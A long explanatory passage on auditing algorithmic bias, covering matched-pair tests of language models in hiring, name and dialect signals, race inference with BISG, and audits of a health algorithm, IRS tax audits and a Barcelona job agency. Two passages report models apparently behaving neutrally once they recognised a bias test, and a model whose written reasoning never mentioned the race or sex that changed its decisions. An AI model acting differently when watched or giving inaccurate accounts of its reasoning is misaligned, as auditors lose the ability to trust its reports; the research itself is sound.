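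The legal consequence of a test result matters at least as much as the choice of metric. If a company only has to explain a poor result, a crude metric can be useful, and the explanation can cover base rates, job requirements and alternatives. If a good result protects the company from being sued, the metric replaces the legal test, and companies will adjust their systems to score well on it. They may only need to lower a cut-off, as with the invented screener. If a poor result is itself an offence, an employer has no opportunity to show that there is a good reason for the disparity, and Demirchyan notes that the bills he reviewed provided no such opportunity.

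A statute must also specify whether applicants or the users of a system bear the risk of error when there is too little data. Under an ordinary significance test, the smallest users will nearly always pass, whether or not they discriminate. An equivalence test would require them to show that their impact ratio exceeds 0.8. To do so, an employer would need about 110 people per group if it selected exactly half of each group, and nearly 1,000 per group if it selected 10%. Most employers never see that many applicants for one job, so a law that relied on such a test would have to let them pool records with other employers using the same tool, or place the duty to test on the developer.

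## Experiments that change only an applicant's apparent race or sex

In a matched-pair experiment, the tester submits two applications that are identical except for a name or some other signal of race or sex, and compares the decisions. Any consistent difference must come from the signal. An employer whose screener selects fewer women than men can reply that the women who applied were less qualified, but differences in qualifications can't explain different decisions on matched applications.

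Researchers used the method on human recruiters long before they used it on software. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago, randomly giving each a White-sounding or Black-sounding name. They answered 1,300 newspaper advertisements with about 5,000 résumés between July 2001 and May 2002, according to Chicago Booth's *Racial Bias in Hiring*. Résumés with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. A stronger résumé also raised callbacks more for applicants with White-sounding names.

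Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US companies. Black names lowered the contact rate by 2.1 percentage points, according to *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026). *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) cites a gap of 1.6 points after allowing for differences between employers and occupations.

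### Running the test on a language model

Gao and colleagues copied this design to test 14 large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text that can follow written instructions. They proceeded as follows:

1. They took about 6,000 entry-level US job postings and wrote four pairs of candidate profiles for each.
2. They gave both profiles in a pair the same education, work history, age and sex, but gave one a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name.
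3. They told the model to act as a hiring manager and answer only "yes" or "no" to inviting the candidate to a phone interview. The model saw one profile at a time, and the instructions never changed.
4. They turned off the random variation that normally makes a model's answers differ from one run to the next.
5. They compared the two answers in each pair.

GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, gave the same answer for both candidates in all but 1,396 of 24,024 pairs. It chose only the White candidate for a callback in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443. The gap in callback rates is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. If names made no difference, the 1,396 split decisions should divide roughly evenly, about 698 each way. By McNemar's test, the standard significance test for paired data, chance is not a plausible explanation for the actual split.

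If the tester gives the model several candidates together, their order has to be varied. If the model's random variation is left on, the tester has to repeat each request to measure how much the answers to the same application differ. It also helps to check that the model can infer the intended race and sex from the application. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) asked models to state the race and sex of invented applicants, and in most cases the answers matched the intended identity more than 90% of the time.

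### Results that point in opposite directions

In 2024 Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan tested three embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that a program can rank résumés by their similarity to a job description. Keita and colleagues report that the models favoured female-associated names in only 11.1% of cases. Wilson and other co-authors repeated the procedure with only male candidates in *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025). When they compared White with Black candidates, about 83% of the top-ranked résumés belonged to White men.

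Gaebler and colleagues found the opposite. They obtained 801 real applications for teaching posts in a Texas school district and made eight versions of each, one for every combination of four racial groups and two sexes. Eight language models gave each version a hiring recommendation from 1 to 5, based on the job description, the résumé and a transcript of the applicant's interview. They rated women moderately higher than men. They also generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than White ones, although these gaps were smaller for models from the French company Mistral.

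The experiment was necessary because no analysis of the real applicants' scores alone could show whether the model was biased or the groups differed in their qualifications. When Gaebler and colleagues compared those scores, Black and Hispanic candidates were more likely than White candidates to score 5 but less likely to score at least 4, though the estimates were imprecise.

GPT-3.5 was one of the models that favoured minority applicants in Texas, yet it favoured White names in the test by Gao and colleagues. The two studies may have used different releases of the model, but their tasks also differed greatly. One used long applications and a five-point scale, while the other used a short profile and a yes-or-no answer.

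Nine of the 13 newer models that Gao and colleagues tested favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and the other four showed no significant gap. Most of the newer models also favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers, in adjusting their models' behaviour after the initial training, first overcorrected the old bias and then moved towards neutrality. That is plausible, but the study tested only one model from 2023 and did not examine how any of the models were trained.

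*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) investigated whether tests of this kind are too simple. The initial instructions warned models against bias, and the gaps were close to zero. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details from Meta, the gap in interview rates for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, then leading commercial models, developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

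Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. The gap remained when Karvonen and Marks deleted Meta's enthusiastic language about diversity, so the language did not explain the result. Part of the effect may be mechanical, because a name can change a yes-or-no decision only for candidates near the model's cut-off, and new instructions can alter how many candidates are near it.

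An employer who reads only a model's explanations would miss this bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the applicant's apparent race or sex changed, and its written reasoning never mentioned race or sex.

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five more recent models, including Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. They sent 40,726 requests about job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients, varying only the name on otherwise identical applications. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. In the yes-or-no version, shortlisting rates for Black and White names differed by only 0.2 percentage points.

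Vohra and Ravikiran planted disparities in the rankings to find out how small a bias their test could detect. They recovered a planted gap of half a standard deviation almost exactly, but could not reliably distinguish a gap of a tenth of a standard deviation from zero. With extra data, they could rule out a penalty of more than about 0.05 places in rankings of four job applicants. They could not rule out penalties of that size in lending or medicine.

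Vohra and Ravikiran's result is consistent with Karvonen and Marks, who also found little bias in a similar setting. Vohra and Ravikiran used minimal instructions with no information about an employer's culture. It remains unclear whether the newest models would stay neutral when given a real employer's instructions.

### Why the task and layout matter

Studies disagree partly because testers give models different tasks. Huy Nghiem and colleagues found in 2024 that GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-70B tended to choose women when picking from a set of candidates, but assigned women lower salaries than equally qualified men. Testing either task alone would have been misleading about both models.

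*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) gave 14 models fictitious appeals for help with rent, medical bills or education, and deliberately varied how the models judged them. When the models rated one appeal at a time on a five-point scale, they gave Black claimants 0.09 points more than White claimants. When they ranked several appeals together, they placed Asian claimants 0.067 positions lower than White claimants and showed no effect for Black claimants. These differences are tiny, but two auditors who each used only one format could reach opposite conclusions about whether the models favor White claimants.

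Vohra and Ravikiran looked for this reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage and did not find it. Their rankings allowed ties, so they may have missed an effect that appears only when a model must rank equal candidates one above the other. The reversal may also occur only in the charity appeals.

Models may behave differently when a test is obvious. Lukk asked models to divide $10,000 among claimants. When the appeals differed only in the claimants' names, nearly all the models split the money equally, and the average racial gap was $36. When he also varied the claimants' circumstances, balancing them across groups to isolate the effect of race, the gap rose to $121. One explanation is that the models recognised the first version as a test of bias.

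Vohra and Ravikiran's models tied every set of otherwise identical applications, including those where the candidates differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. These ties do not prove that a model had a hidden preference. The data support a simpler explanation, that the models gave equal candidates the equal ranks they deserve. But the ties make a test that uses only such applications uninformative, so an auditor who wants to learn how a model ranks people needs candidates of varying quality.

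Varying the candidates can introduce new errors. Vohra and Ravikiran found that the candidate listed first in a group of four gained 0.11 places on average. In standardised terms, this was about twice the largest effect of race on the same rankings, though the difference between the two effects was within statistical error. A tester who always listed the White candidate first would mistake this advantage for racial bias. Testers can avoid this by putting each group in each position equally often, and doing the same with strong and weak applications.

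Even careful testers can mistake a difference between applications for racial bias. In one of their side experiments, Vohra and Ravikiran reworded the instructions and saw an apparent shift of 0.32 points against Black names. However, the Black and White names in that batch had been attached to different applications. When they compared comparable applications, the shift shrank to 0.01.

### What a name signals

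Besides race and sex, a name can suggest a person's age, income, education or country of birth, and a model may react to any of these. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little evidence that employers were inferring social class from the names they used, but they studied human recruiters in two cities. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a set of tests for automated decisions, does not interpret its results for Hispanic names as effects of race because the names also suggest that a person is an immigrant.

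*Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that every model it tested tended to favour female, older, more popular and more stereotypically White names. The racial result conflicts with the findings of Gao and colleagues and of Karvonen and Marks, although the 2026 paper's trials were contrived choices between names. Popularity is a particular problem for testers because a distinctively Black name may also be rarer than the White name they pair it with.

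Using many names for each group prevents one unusual name from determining the result. Keita and colleagues used at least 670 different full names for each combination of race and sex. But if most of the names for one group also suggest a lower income, adding more of them will not separate the effect of race from the effect of class.

Another useful check is to include an application with no name. This shows whether a gap between groups comes from a penalty for one or a bonus for the other, which comparing two names cannot show. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared named résumés with nameless copies and found that some models gave lower scores to any named applicant, while others gave higher ones.

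Names can also be too weak a signal of race. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) asked models to infer users' race from different signals. GPT-5.2 correctly identified Black users 99% of the time when given an explicit label, but only 9% to 36% of the time when given just a first name, depending on the list of names. Vohra and Ravikiran did not measure how well their models inferred race from the names they used, so some of their null results could be due to the models failing to identify the applicant's race.

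### Dialect and other indirect signals

A model can appear fair when a prompt mentions race and still treat people differently because of how they write. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues showed this in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024). Without mentioning race, they gave language models texts in African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak, and in Standard American English, then asked the models to judge the speakers.

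The models matched speakers of African American English with significantly less prestigious jobs. In a hypothetical murder case, they chose the death penalty significantly more often when the defendant's statement was in that dialect. Yet their answers to direct questions about African Americans were positive. Training models on human feedback, a standard way of making their answers more acceptable, widened the gap between these direct answers and their judgments of the dialect. A developer who tested only the direct answers would have concluded that this training had worked.

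Tonneau and colleagues compared dialect, names, explicit labels and records of earlier conversations as signals of a user's race, using 14.8 million requests for medical, legal and salary advice. They tested three models on each kind of advice, and in eight of the nine combinations, at least two signals led to opposite conclusions about whether Black or White users received the more favourable response. Responses usually differed little by race when names were the signal, but often differed when dialect or explicit labels were. A tester using only one signal would have disagreed with the majority of signals about the direction of racial bias 32% of the time.

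The dialect effect is less clearly a reaction to race. One of the three models, OLMo2, never identified a user as Black from dialect, yet its answers to dialect prompts differed more than the other two models' answers did. The dialect prompts were also easier to read by a standard measure, and ease of reading predicted the models' answers in all nine combinations. A model might therefore be responding to vocabulary or apparent formality. To a job applicant who writes in African American English, the lower score matters more than its cause, but the cause affects what kind of discrimination a lawyer could allege.

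Colleges can have a similar effect. Karvonen and Marks removed the names from résumés and added membership of an alumni network at either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a predominantly White one (Georgetown or Emory). Several models favoured the applicants from the historically Black colleges. The colleges differ in other ways, but the gap shrank when the researchers neutralised the models' internal representation of race, which suggests that the models had inferred race from the college.

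### What changing one trait leaves out

An experiment that changes only the name assumes that race or sex can be separated from the rest of an application, which is often untrue of real résumés. Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool marked down the phrase "women's chess club" and favoured verbs that men used more often. If a tester had changed only "Emily" to "Greg", both versions would have contained the same clubs and verbs, and the test might not have detected the bias.

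Keita and colleagues measured how much the results of such tests depend on what the tester changes. They made twelve versions of 2,484 résumés and asked five older models to estimate a salary for each. The male and female versions had different names, titles and pronouns, but also different descriptions, such as "decisive" for a man and "empathetic" for a woman. Every model's average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 1% to 2.8%.

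In a follow-up with 300 résumés and four models, they measured the effect of the wording separately from that of the name, title and pronouns. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the gap, and the wording accounted for the rest. Whether the full gap counts as sex bias depends on how men and women actually describe themselves. If women use "empathetic" more often, a model that assigns lower pay to résumés containing the word harms women as a group, even if their names have no effect. Otherwise, the researchers' choice of adjectives created much of the gap.

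Removing names from applications has the same weakness as changing them. When Gaebler and colleagues deleted names, pronouns and other obvious clues to race and sex from the Texas applications, the differences in selection rates between the actual groups of applicants hardly changed. A simple statistical model could still predict both race and sex quite accurately from what remained.

### From a model's score to a hiring decision

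Employers rarely use a language model exactly as researchers do. A vendor may add its own instructions, or use one model to summarise a résumé and another to score it. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) analysed nearly one million résumé summaries written by four models. Changing the applicant's name left the facts in the summaries largely the same but slightly altered the evaluative language, mostly in extreme cases. In a simulated hiring process, these differences made decisions less stable without consistently favouring one group. An audit that compares only group averages could miss this, even though individual applicants would gain or lose because of their names.

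A person usually makes the final decision, and employers often present this as a safeguard. Wilson and colleagues tested this safeguard with 528 people recruited online. Participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Four candidates were qualified, two of them White and two from one other racial group. The fifth was unqualified, and the researchers discarded any trial in which a participant chose that person. In the remaining trials, participants therefore had to choose two people from one group and one from the other.

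The participants saw recommendations that supposedly came from an AI system, but the researchers had set the amount of bias. The results for high-status jobs were:

| Advice shown | Recommendations favouring White candidates | Participants choosing more White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Biased as much as tested models | 74% | 75% |
| Same bias, reversed | 26% | 25% |
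| White candidates only | 100% | 90% |
| Non-White candidates only | 0% | 9% |

With advice that recommended only White candidates, participants would on average select about 95% of the qualified White candidates and 55% of the qualified non-White candidates, an impact ratio of 0.58. These participants showed no racial preference when they chose alone. Even those who considered the advice poor followed it to some extent. When it favoured only non-White candidates, their chance of choosing more White candidates was about 45 percentage points lower than without advice.

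Professional recruiters who have more time and are responsible for the result might be better at resisting bad advice. But the experiment shows that a human reviewer won't necessarily correct a biased model. It also shows that testing the model alone isn't enough, because its effect on hiring depends on how closely people follow its advice.

### Use in a discrimination claim

Matched-pair evidence best supports a claim of disparate treatment, because it shows what the system would have done if only the applicant's apparent race or sex had been different. Title VII also protects White and male applicants, so an employer could not defend a model that favours Black women by pointing out that older software favoured White men.

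An experiment on a public chatbot would still be weak evidence against a particular employer. Someone suing over a commercial product, as the plaintiff in *Mobley v. Workday* is doing, would want to test that product with the employer's own settings. Even then, an average gap of two points across thousands of invented applicants does not show that a particular real applicant lost a job because of it. A court would also have to decide whether an employer acts "because of" race when a name changes its software's output and nobody at the company intended this or knew about it.

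Matched-pair experiments give weaker support to a disparate impact claim. A penalty for a dialect or a college could support such a claim, since both are neutral features that affect racial groups differently, but the claimant would also need to show how the penalty changes selection rates among real applicants. The experiments cannot show this, because the tester chooses the applicants and gives them equal qualifications.

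For the same reason, an employer can pass the experiment and still break discrimination law. Duke Power's aptitude tests, which the Supreme Court found unlawful in *Griggs*, would have passed, since two people who gave the same answers would have received the same score whatever their race.

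## Audits that use the records of systems in use

An organisation's records can show how a system has treated real people, which experiments with invented applicants cannot. They may contain the system's inputs and scores, the decisions staff made and what later happened to the people. Outsiders rarely see more than some of the decisions.

An auditor who has the scores and later outcomes can check whether people with the same score have similar outcomes in each group. The auditor can also compare scores with decisions to see whether staff correct the system's errors. If the inputs are available, the auditor can train a new model on the same people with a different target and see who it would have selected.

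### A health algorithm that predicted cost

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, had all of these records for a commercial tool that US health systems use to choose patients for extra care programmes. These programmes give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million Americans a year. Working with a large hospital, the researchers studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. For its programme, the hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

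The score was supposed to reflect a patient's need for care, so the audit first compared the health of Black and White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. A count of diagnoses can miss illness in people who seldom see a doctor, but laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score.

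The disparity arose because the developer had trained the model to predict each patient's medical costs in the coming year. The model did this about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients had costs of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, probably because they faced more barriers to care and had less trust in doctors. A model that predicted costs accurately therefore underestimated how ill Black patients were, even though it did not use race as an input. A developer who checked the scores only against costs would have found almost nothing wrong.

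To measure the effect on access to the programme, the researchers simulated a correction. They replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the percentage of automatically identified patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

No working model could be expected to achieve that, because the simulation used illnesses the patients turned out to have. For a more realistic comparison, the researchers trained three models on the same kind of data, changing only the target, and looked at the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

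| Target | Black share of top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness nearly doubled the Black share. It also identified fewer of the most expensive patients, which matters to a health system that partly aims to save money.

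The doctors who made the final decisions did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, which is well within statistical error of the actual figure. Choosing those with the worst predicted health in each score band would have produced 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. When the manufacturer and the researchers tried a target that combined health with cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758. This was a trial, and the paper describes wider release of the new target as a goal.

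### Inferring race from names and addresses

The hospital had asked its patients about their race. Many organisations have not asked, and some are not allowed to. US law generally bars lenders from asking, except for mortgages, and European law restricts the use of data on ethnicity even for bias testing. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) calls self-reported data the gold standard, but notes that they are often incomplete and that the gaps are often not random.

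Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) estimates race from a person's surname and address. Census tables give the share of people with a surname who belong to each racial group, and the share of each group that lives in a particular area. BISG combines them as follows:

P(group | surname, area) = P(group | surname) × P(area | group) ÷ the sum of that product over all groups

Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white. One neighbourhood is home to 6 of every 100,000 Black Americans and 1 of every 100,000 white Americans. Multiplying each group's share of the surname by its rate in the neighbourhood gives 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so someone with that surname who lives there has a 2.4 / 3.0 = 80% probability of being Black. In another neighbourhood, home to 3 of every 100,000 Black Americans and 8 of every 100,000 white Americans, the products are 1.2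 and 4.8, and a person with the same surname has a 20% probability of being Black.

A later version adds first names. If the person in the first neighbourhood has a first name three times as common among Black people as among white people, the products become 7.2 and 0.6, and the probability rises to 92%.

The method assumes that among people of the same race, surname and address are unrelated. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) points out that this is often false, since people may live near relatives who share their name. LinkedIn has used the method to measure bias in its algorithms. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024) notes reports that the method works less well for younger people, possibly because it relies on the 2010 census.

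Even fairly accurate estimates can distort a disparity. Suppose a lender refuses 60 of 200 Black applicants (30%) and 80 of 800 white applicants (10%). An auditor who does not know their race labels each person with the group that BISG considers more likely:

| | Labelled Black | Labelled white |
|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 140 | 60 |
| White applicants | 40 | 760 |

The labels are right for 90% of applicants. If the errors are unrelated to who was refused, the lender refused 46 of the 180 people labelled Black (26%) and 94 of the 820 labelled white (11%). The measured gap is 14 percentage points instead of the true 20, because each labelled group includes members of the other. The impact ratio for approvals rises from 0.78 to 0.84, so a lender that fails the four-fifths rule appears to pass it.

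Real errors are seldom so neutral. The method is most likely to mislabel Black people who live in mostly white areas and white people who live in mostly Black areas. If incomes and refusals also vary by area, the lender might refuse only 6 of the 60 Black applicants labelled white, but 14 of the 40 white applicants labelled Black. If each race's overall refusal rate is unchanged, the auditor would find that the lender refused 68 of the 180 people labelled Black (38%) and 72 of the 820 labelled white (9%), an estimated gap of 29 points.

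Xin and colleagues combined car insurance prices with North Carolina voter records, which include self-reported race, and found that inferring race could make disparities look larger or smaller. They also cite two studies of mortgage data in which inferred race exaggerated disparities. McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023) report in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* that errors in inferred race generally make disparities look smaller, and they offer a statistical correction. The correction assumes that surnames are unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race who live in the same place and are alike in other recorded respects. That assumption would be risky for software that reads applicants' names, since a language model may treat two Black applicants differently if only one has a name it associates with Black people.

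### Tax audits and the choice of target

An auditor can also calculate bounds on the true disparity instead of a single figure. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, did this for the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, which does not collect data on race. They used first names, surnames and addresses to estimate probabilities for each taxpayer's race, and worked with those probabilities instead of assigning each person to a racial group.

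Suppose a tax agency audits 26 of 1,000 people who each have an 80% probability of being Black, and 14 of 1,000 people who each have a 20% probability. There are two ways to estimate the racial gap:

- Weighting counts each person as partly Black and partly not. Black taxpayers then account for 0.8 × 26 + 0.2 × 14 = 23.6 audits per 1,000, and others for 16.4, a gap of 0.72 percentage points.
- Regression draws a line through the two audit rates. The rate rises by 1.2 points as the probability goes from 20% to 80%, so it would rise by 2 points from 0% to 100%.

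Weighting gives the correct gap if Black and other taxpayers face the same audit rate when their names and addresses imply the same probability of being Black. Regression gives the correct gap if taxpayers of the same race face the same audit rate regardless of that estimated probability. If being Black and having a higher estimated probability are each associated with more audits when the other is held constant, the true gap lies between the two results.

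To check this, Elzayn and colleagues matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records and found that both associations held for taxpayers as a whole. They then applied the two methods to about 148 million tax returns for 2014. Weighting gave audit rates of 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for others. The limits for the gap were 0.81 and 1.34 percentage points, so the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others.

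In the main analysis, about 70% of the gap came from differences between Black and other taxpayers who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to low- and middle-income workers. The IRS audited Black claimants at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate for other claimants. About another fifth of the gap arose because Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the credit, and the IRS audits claimants more than four times as often as other taxpayers. Software selects most of the EITC returns to be audited and does not use race, so the researchers considered disparate treatment an unlikely cause.

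The researchers then checked whether Black claimants had underpaid more. They used 71,878 audits from 2010 to 2014 that the IRS had conducted on randomly selected taxpayers to measure compliance, because ordinary audits reveal errors only on the returns the IRS chose to examine. Among claimants who had underpaid by similar amounts, they found that the IRS still audited Black claimants more often.

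The researchers also used the random audits to test other ways of choosing whom to audit. They ranked claimants by different targets and selected 1.45% of all claimants each time. The audit rates below come from the weighting method, which tends to understate the gap.

| How returns are selected | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| IRS practice in 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
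| Largest predicted overclaims of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest actual overclaims of credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest predicted total underpayment | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest actual total underpayment | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The main IRS selection program was designed to find people who claimed credits they were not entitled to. Selecting returns by predicted overclaims produces nearly the same racial gap as the agency's real audits, while selecting them by predicted total unpaid tax reverses the gap. The results differ because the two methods find different kinds of errors. Errors about which children a taxpayer may claim lead to large overclaims of credits, and they are more common on Black claimants' returns (27%, against 16% for others). The biggest total underpayments come mostly from people who hide so much business income that they appear poor enough to qualify for the credits,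 and who are disproportionately not Black.

The target explains only part of the gap. Selecting the largest predicted overclaims gives a gap of 1.75 points, compared with 1.08 for the largest actual overclaims, so the prediction errors also seem to affect Black claimants more. One possible reason is that the birth records of children on their returns more often lack information about the father, which makes eligibility harder to verify.

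The agency had a practical reason to pursue credits. Auditing a return with substantial business income cost about $370, against $23 for other EITC returns, and switching away from credits would raise the share of such returns among those selected from 3% to 93%. But the selected returns would contain an average of $10,164 in unpaid tax instead of $5,952, and the extra tax detected would exceed the extra cost. In a letter published by the Treasury, the Audit Disparities Fairness Tax Administration Subcommittee (2024) wrote that outside demands to crack down on overpayments had also influenced how IRS staff set the algorithms.

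In a letter to Congress, the IRS (2023) said that its own work had confirmed the study's general findings. *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a later inspection by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, found that the division responsible for most EITC audits had cut the number it started from 183,607 to 86,521, a fall of 53%. The IRS was also testing two new selection models, but had set no measurable goal for reducing the racial disparity. Fewer EITC audits will spare many Black taxpayers an audit, but the ratio of Black claimants' audit rate to that of other claimants could stay the same unless the IRS changes how it selects returns.

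### Following job seekers through seven stages

An auditor cannot examine a system's target if the vendor keeps it secret. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, faced this problem at Barcelona Activa, a public agency that proposes job seekers to employers. The audit covered about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy between September 2017 and September 2022, and traced the process through seven stages:

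1. An employer submits a vacancy.
2. The agency assigns it to an analyst.
3. The analyst turns the requirements into filters and keywords, of which the agency keeps no record.
4. The analyst searches TalentClue, a commercial platform that allows filtering by sex and age. The vendor did not disclose how it matches and ranks candidates.
5. TalentClue returns matching profiles. The agency does not know who was left out.
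6. The analyst draws up a shortlist, without formal criteria or written reasons.
7. The employer interviews candidates and decides, but does not systematically report the result.

The records therefore gave figures for only some of these stages:

| Stage and measure | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Before the search: share of registered candidates | 51.5% | 48.5% |
| Search results: average minimum salary of matched vacancies | €16,492 | €17,639 |
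| Shortlisting rate, jobs under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% |
| Shortlisting rate, jobs at €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% |
| Shortlisting rate, jobs over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% |
| Shortlisting rate, part-time jobs | 12.12% | 11.74% |
| Shortlisting rate, full-time jobs | 9.00% | 11.87% |
| Shortlisting rate, candidates aged 46 to 55 | 10.4% | 13.3% |
| Employer's decision: share of recorded hires | 49.8% | 50.2% |

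Women's share of recorded hires is close to their share of registered candidates, and the difference is not statistically significant. Yet women had an impact ratio of 0.79 in shortlisting for mid-salary jobs and 0.76 for full-time jobs. In real estate and architecture, they made up 27% of the candidates matched to vacancies but only 15% of those shortlisted. Galdón-Clavell concludes that an audit of overall results would miss these disparities. But an audit that compared overall shortlisting rates would have found a gap of about 6.5 percentage points in 2017, although by 2022 it had narrowed to less than 1.3.

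The most striking gap is the absence of workers aged 55 and over, who make up 15.6% of Barcelona's labour force but do not appear in the data at all. They may not have registered, analysts may have filtered them out, or someone may have removed them when preparing the dataset. An impact ratio could not reveal their absence, because a selection rate cannot be calculated for a group with no applications. The audit found it by comparing the candidates with official labour statistics.

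Some of the other figures are weaker. The agency shortlisted non-binary candidates at less than a third of the rate for men, but only 285 candidates were non-binary. It shortlisted less than 10% of men in each of the three salary bands but 11.89% of men overall, so the bands must leave out many vacancies. The audit also reports that the agency forwarded 0.077% of the 242 candidates from outside the EU to employers. At least one of these figures must be wrong, because one person out of 242 is 0.41%.

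The audit also cannot establish what caused the disparities. A shortlisting gap in Barcelona might come from the platform, the analysts, the employers' requirements or differences between the candidates. A quarter of the records lack the candidate's gender, and none include skills, qualifications or work experience. If the agency had kept those details, an auditor could have used a test that Ferrara proposes for rankings whose scoring method is secret. The test removes from both the ranking and the protected characteristic whatever the recorded qualifications can explain, then checks whether the two are still related.

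### Missing outcomes, biased outcomes and access

Most organisations learn outcomes only for the people they select. Suppose a benefits agency investigates 100 of 1,000 claims from each of two groups and finds 40 fraudulent claims in each, so the predictive value of its selections is 40% for both. If the first group has 10 more fraudulent claims that nobody investigated and the second has 160, the agency missed 20% of the fraud in one group and 80% in the other. It could not detect this difference from its records, because they don't show which of the uninvestigated claims were fraudulent.

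The health audit largely avoided this problem because the hospital had data on patients' costs and illnesses whether or not they joined the programme. The tax audit study relied on randomly selected audits. A lender or employer could do something similar by accepting a small random sample of the people its model would reject, but it would have to bear the cost of any bad loans or hires. Even at the IRS, random audits made up only about 2% of audits for 2014.

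Outcome data can be complete and still biased, as the medical costs were. The bias in tax records is less obvious. The IRS conducts most EITC audits by post and generally disallows a claim if the taxpayer does not reply in time. Elzayn and colleagues note that failure to reply does not necessarily mean someone was ineligible, and that it is more common among Black taxpayers. A model trained on the results of ordinary audits could therefore learn to predict who will not reply.

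Auditors also need someone to give them access. The hospital could provide its patients' records and scores without the manufacturer's involvement, and Obermeyer and colleagues had no contact with the company until they finished their analysis. The tax researchers worked with IRS and Treasury staff, but confidentiality rules prevented them from publishing details of how the agency selects returns. Barcelona Activa cooperated fully but could not give its auditor the logic of the platform it used. If an owner refuses access, outsiders generally need a legal power to compel disclosure, such as a regulator's investigation or a court order.

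## What happened when biased systems were corrected

Developers can correct a biased system by retraining it on different data, moving its cut-off, adjusting its outputs or switching to another model. Checking whether the correction worked requires measuring the bias before and after, preferably on people whose records were not used to design the correction. Corrections have gone best where helping one group did not disadvantage anyone else.

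### Face classification after a public audit

For *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. They ran products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ on portraits of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The products misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

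All three companies released new versions within seven months. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) reports that in a re-audit, the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The improvement did not come at the expense of other groups, and overall error fell by 5.7 to 8.3 points.

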